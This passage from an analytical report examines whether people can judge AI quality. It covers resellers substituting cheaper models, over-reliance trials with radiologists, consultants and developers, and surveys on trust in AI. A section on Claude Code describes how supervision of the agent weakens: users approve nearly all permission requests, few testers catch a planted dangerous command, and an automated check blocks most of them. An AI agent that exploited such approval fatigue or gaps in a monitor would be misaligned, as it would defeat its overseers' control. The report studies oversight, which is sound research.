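| The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model and the results |
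| Companies that build the model into their own products | Information about its capabilities and limitations |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the law classes them as posing a systemic risk. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must also make clear to them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

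The lawyer choosing a contract assistant would get little of the information she needs. The assistant's developer would receive a description of the underlying model's limitations, but the law does not require the developer to share it with her. She could read the public summary of the training content, a subject on which companies are especially secretive, according to the transparency index. But the summary includes no quality rating like the one that identified every lemon in the laboratory market.

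The Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers will have to state how accurate the systems are in instructions to the organisations that use them, but this duty does not apply yet. An assistant that checks commercial contracts for a company would probably not count as high-risk. None of these rules gives an API customer a way to verify which model answered her request.

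### Whether this is a lemons market

Zhang and colleagues compare the reseller market to a market for lemons, because sellers know where they send each request while buyers see only a model's name and a price. The comparison holds for hidden quality, but adverse selection also requires good sellers to leave the market.

This could plausibly happen among resellers. Suppose a reseller pays the official price of $10 for every million tokens, while a rival supplies a cheaper model under the same name and charges $7. Customers who can't tell the difference will choose the rival, and the honest reseller will lose money if it matches the price. But reseller E, which passed the fingerprint test on six of eight models, was operating at the same time as A, which passed on three. Four resellers closed, but that is evidence of adverse selection only if they were better than those that stayed.

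Moral hazard fits some of the findings better than adverse selection does. If the resellers did cut back Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, they lowered quality in a way customers could not observe, which can happen without good sellers leaving the market. The voting errors may involve neither mechanism, since a company may not know how often its assistant gets election rules wrong.

In response to customers' doubts, several resellers outside the audited group now display badges saying that their models have passed verification. Independent websites also offer to test whether a service runs the model it advertises. Buyers learn nothing from a badge that any seller can copy, but a reliable outside test could help honest resellers charge enough to stay in business.

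To find out whether good sellers are leaving the market, an auditor would have to test many sellers, record their prices and follow them for a year or more. It would be strong evidence of adverse selection if faithful sellers closed or began substituting cheaper models more often than the rest, and if they did so less often where customers could see audit results.

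## Field trials, usage records and surveys

Trials with professionals, suppliers' usage records and surveys all offer some evidence of whether people notice how good an AI is. Their results often conflict, because what people say about an AI can differ from how they use it and from how much it helps them.

### Radiologists who misread the AI's advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. For some patients, the radiologists also saw the clinical history, an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, or both. The AI was a 2019 system and used only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

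The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and fell when it gave an intermediate probability.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One is that radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her 70% sure of it, and the AI's estimate is 30%. If the AI usually gives much higher estimates for X-rays with such a shadow, 30% should make her less sure. But if she treats the estimate as independent evidence, she will take it as mild support for her diagnosis, because it is above the average for all patients.

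Radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the researchers' model, an ideal user gives a weight of 1 to both her own reading and whatever the AI adds to it. Radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26.

The table shows how the AI changed radiologists' errors, depending on how good its estimate was as evidence. The error is the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the specialists' verdict, and it averaged 22 percentage points.

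| The AI's estimate, given what the radiologist had already seen | Share of cases | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence than it appeared | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Weaker evidence than it appeared | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Evidence for the opposite conclusion | 23% | +4.2 points |

These changes almost exactly cancelled out, so the average effect was about zero even though radiologists followed the AI too little in some cases and too much in others.

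The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, though only 16% considered it inaccurate and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Asking them what they thought of the AI would not have revealed this.

The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Having a radiologist consult the AI and then decide was rarely the best option in this study. The results could differ for newer systems, especially any that can also read the clinical history, since having that history made radiologists more accurate.

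### Consultants on a task the AI did badly

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 tasks that suited OpenAI's GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product. On these tasks, consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. Anyone who refused to use it for them would probably have been relying on it too little.

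The other consultants had to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

| Access to AI | Right answer | Score for coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

Judging by these averages, at least 13 in every 100 consultants got the problem wrong because they had GPT-4. The consultants with GPT-4 also wrote more coherent answers, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the less accurate group. The overview of prompting did not protect consultants from mistakes. It may have made them rely on the AI more, but the 11-percentage-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

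According to MIT Sloan, Dell'Acqua said that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The shorter times fit that explanation, but times would also be shorter if the AI had just saved people some writing.

The experiment shows that highly skilled people can over-rely on an AI for the kind of work they do every day. Because it used a single problem, chosen for its difficulty, it can't tell us how often this happens.

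### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The consultants did tasks written for the experiment, whereas the research organisation METR studied software developers doing their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, most of which took no more than a few hours. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models from that period.

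Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. On a task that takes an hour without AI, a developer would expect to need 46 minutes, take 71 and later believe it had taken 48. The 19% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' belief that AI had saved them time.

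The developers misjudged the cost term in the delegation rule. Prompting the AI and then checking and repairing its code took more time than the AI saved, yet they used it on about 84% of the tasks where the researchers allowed it, even though they were free to work without it. They were not over-relying in the sense of accepting bad work, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and most reported making major changes to its code.

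Some developers found working with AI less tiring and may have been happy to take longer. That would make using AI reasonable, but it would not explain why they thought they had saved time.

An earlier trial of 96 Google engineers had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) estimated that AI made the engineers about 21% faster at a complex task, though with a wide margin of error. The results need not conflict. The Google engineers all did a task set by the researchers, while METR's developers worked on large projects they already knew very well, so the AI had less to contribute.

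### Why using the AI did not correct the belief

The developers in METR's study could easily check the quality of the AI's code by testing it. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The time saved was therefore closer to a credence good.

Careful records would not have helped an individual developer much. Each did only about 15 tasks for the trial, so an estimate from one developer's tasks would be about four times as uncertain as the trial's. A company could get a better estimate by pooling many developers' tasks and randomly choosing the tasks on which they may use AI.

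Developers could not correct their belief because they lacked evidence, but that does not explain why they were so optimistic. They may have expected a benefit because others did. Economists who predicted the trial's result expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%, so both groups were even further off than the developers. Work that takes less effort may also feel faster.

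The mistake matters beyond the time developers lost. If customers can't tell whether a tool saves them time, they may keep paying for one that doesn't, so continued use is weak evidence that a tool is good. For the same reason, a supplier that makes its tool faster may win few customers by doing so.

### METR's follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026). By then, many developers were using agents that could complete a whole task.

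| Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes that AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put others off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken if they worked on something else while an agent was running.

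A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 30% of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 15% of her time overall. But if she keeps half of the tasks that benefit out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only about 9%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. This argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks benefit most from AI. Developers in the first trial misjudged the average benefit, but they might still have been right about which tasks benefited more than others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect and estimates a speedup of about 20%, but does not present this as a best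 guess.

The developers' refusal to give up AI shows that they value it, but not that it makes them faster. In the first trial, most of those who used Cursor wanted to keep using it, even though AI had slowed them down.

### What AI users say they gain

In spring 2026, METR also asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how much they gained from AI (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Reported increases in the value of their work were smaller, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

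Both answers could be right. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would otherwise have taken her ten. She did the task ten times as fast. But if she would never have spent ten hours on the chart, and it is worth no more to her than an hour of her usual work, she has gained nothing.

For comparison, the returning developers in METR's second trial worked about 1.2 times as fast with AI, or 1.6 times at the optimistic end of the margin of error. Part of the gap between the trial and the survey may reflect different people and newer tools. METR also has some evidence that survey respondents exaggerated. Seven claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

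METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is unlikely to be typical.

### How supervision of agents changes with experience

Usage records don't rely on users' memories, but the company that sells the product usually holds them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own data on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

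New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking every step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit this account, but a higher rate of interruption doesn't prove that experienced users supervise as closely as before. People who approve each action can refuse the bad ones, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

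Asking users to approve each action may never have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement that also relies on company data, reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

A test with 1,053 paid software testers is better evidence. Anthropic replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

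An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A user who hands over the reviewing of commands to such a check may therefore be safer than before, even though she has delegated more. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it used these results to justify turning the check on by default.

That change, which began in August 2026 for individual and team plans, also makes later records harder to interpret, since a user may now let Claude Code act without her approval just because she never changed the settings.

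Data from other companies would show whether these patterns are specific to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who analyzed usage at Perplexity, an AI search company, and found that people mostly used it for productivity and learning. That finding doesn't show how closely people supervise an AI. Anthropic also cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. This fits the trend in Claude Code, but Sarkar's finding is about experience as a developer, not experience with an agent.

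### Why people might delegate more over time

An increase in delegation could be good or bad for users, depending on its cause. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Better models | New and experienced users both delegate more after a better model comes out |
| Learning | Each person delegates more where the agent does well and less where it does badly |
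| Selection of users | Each person delegates as much as before, but cautious people stop using the product |
| Complacency | Each person checks less and misses more errors, although the agent is no more reliable |

Selection alone could produce Anthropic's figures. Suppose 80% of new users are cautious and approve everything automatically in 10% of sessions, while the other 20% are confident and do so in 60%. The average is 20%. If enough cautious users leave that confident users make up 60% of those who reach 750 sessions, the average rises to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The analysis covered people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day and was probably unusual from the start.

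There is also some evidence for the other explanations. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models and learning could both explain this. However, the success rate relies on Claude's own judgment of whether each task succeeded. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which is evidence of complacency, at least over a few hours.

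To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session and check whether the work they accepted was correct. A larger sample alone would not be enough. A later Anthropic report on Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each. A supplier could also isolate a new model's effect by giving it to randomly chosen users first. It could measure complacency by occasionally inserting harmless test errors, with users' consent, and checking whether users catch fewer over time.

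Outside researchers could do some of this work. Anthropic let several groups analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their findings for accuracy, privacy, misuse and confidential information, but could not stop them from publishing inconvenient results. This makes the analysis more independent, but two months is a short time to observe changes in people's habits.

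### Trust in an AI, a person and a team

Usage records do not show what people would like to delegate if they could. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 activities, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each person rated nine activities, one from each area of life. For each activity, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both.

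On average, people trusted a human working with AI (3.43) about as much as a human alone (3.41), and trusted the AI agent alone less (3.02). Trust in the AI alone ranged from 2.49 for mental health to 3.33 for learning.

People wanted an AI to do "a lot" or all of the task in 41% of cases, and none of it in 16%. Refusals were most common for mental health (32%) and least common for learning and travel (about 10% each). The question asked people to imagine that the AI could do the whole task, so doubts about its ability may not fully explain the refusals. People who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted the AI to do less, and some may have wanted to keep control.

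For each extra point of trust in the AI, people's rating of how much they wanted it to do was about half a point higher, with both rated on five-point scales. This does not prove that trust made them more willing to delegate, because they answered both questions in one sitting, and someone who liked the idea of an AI travel agent could easily have rated both highly.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep control. People asked for help or collaboration in 66% of the written answers, and asked the AI to do the task itself in 48%. But they explicitly asked to review the work, approve it or make the final decision in only 9%. Many people may take such control for granted, or they may think about it less than the researchers suggest. The researchers did not ask this question of people who wanted no AI at all, so the answers leave out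 the strongest objections.

The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour. All the respondents had used AI before, and 62% viewed it positively, so the general public may trust AI less than they did.

### Why people use AI that they say they distrust

Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Yet AI has become part of daily life for many people. Several explanations are possible, and the evidence allows a partial test of some of them.

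Employers probably require some workers to use ChatGPT, but this cannot explain most of its use. An analysis by Chatterji and colleagues, which Wheeler and colleagues also cite, found that more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations were unrelated to work.

The contrast between national surveys and usage records may arise partly because the people who distrust AI are not the ones who use it. But everyone in Wheeler and colleagues' survey had used AI, and on average they still trusted it less than a human worker.

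*People distrust AI in general but trust it for particular tasks.* The differences between activities support this explanation. Once the researchers accounted for people's views about each task, their general attitude to AI did not clearly predict how much they wanted to delegate. Concern about privacy did not predict it either. A person can worry about AI's effect on society, or about her data, and still think it gives good advice about trains.

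*People use AI because it is cheap.* Suppose someone thinks a travel adviser would give her the right answer 90% of the time and a free AI 75% of the time. If the right answer is worth $20 to her and the adviser charges $15, she gains $3 on average by paying the adviser and $15 by using the AI. So she can sensibly use the AI even though she trusts it less. The survey had no question about what people's alternatives would cost, so it cannot show how common this is.

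One possible explanation is that people consult AI without relying on it, which fits the many requests for help and collaboration. But the radiologists and consultants also kept the final decision, and the AI's advice still led some of them to worse answers.

A better test would follow the same people for several weeks. They would record, each time they used an AI, how likely they thought it was to be right, whether they checked the answer and what they would have done without it. Researchers would then grade the answers. If people mostly used AI where they expected it to be right, or where checking was easy, their behaviour would be consistent with their doubts about it. If they also accepted unchecked answers that they thought were probably worse than their own, they would be over-relying on AI by their own estimates.
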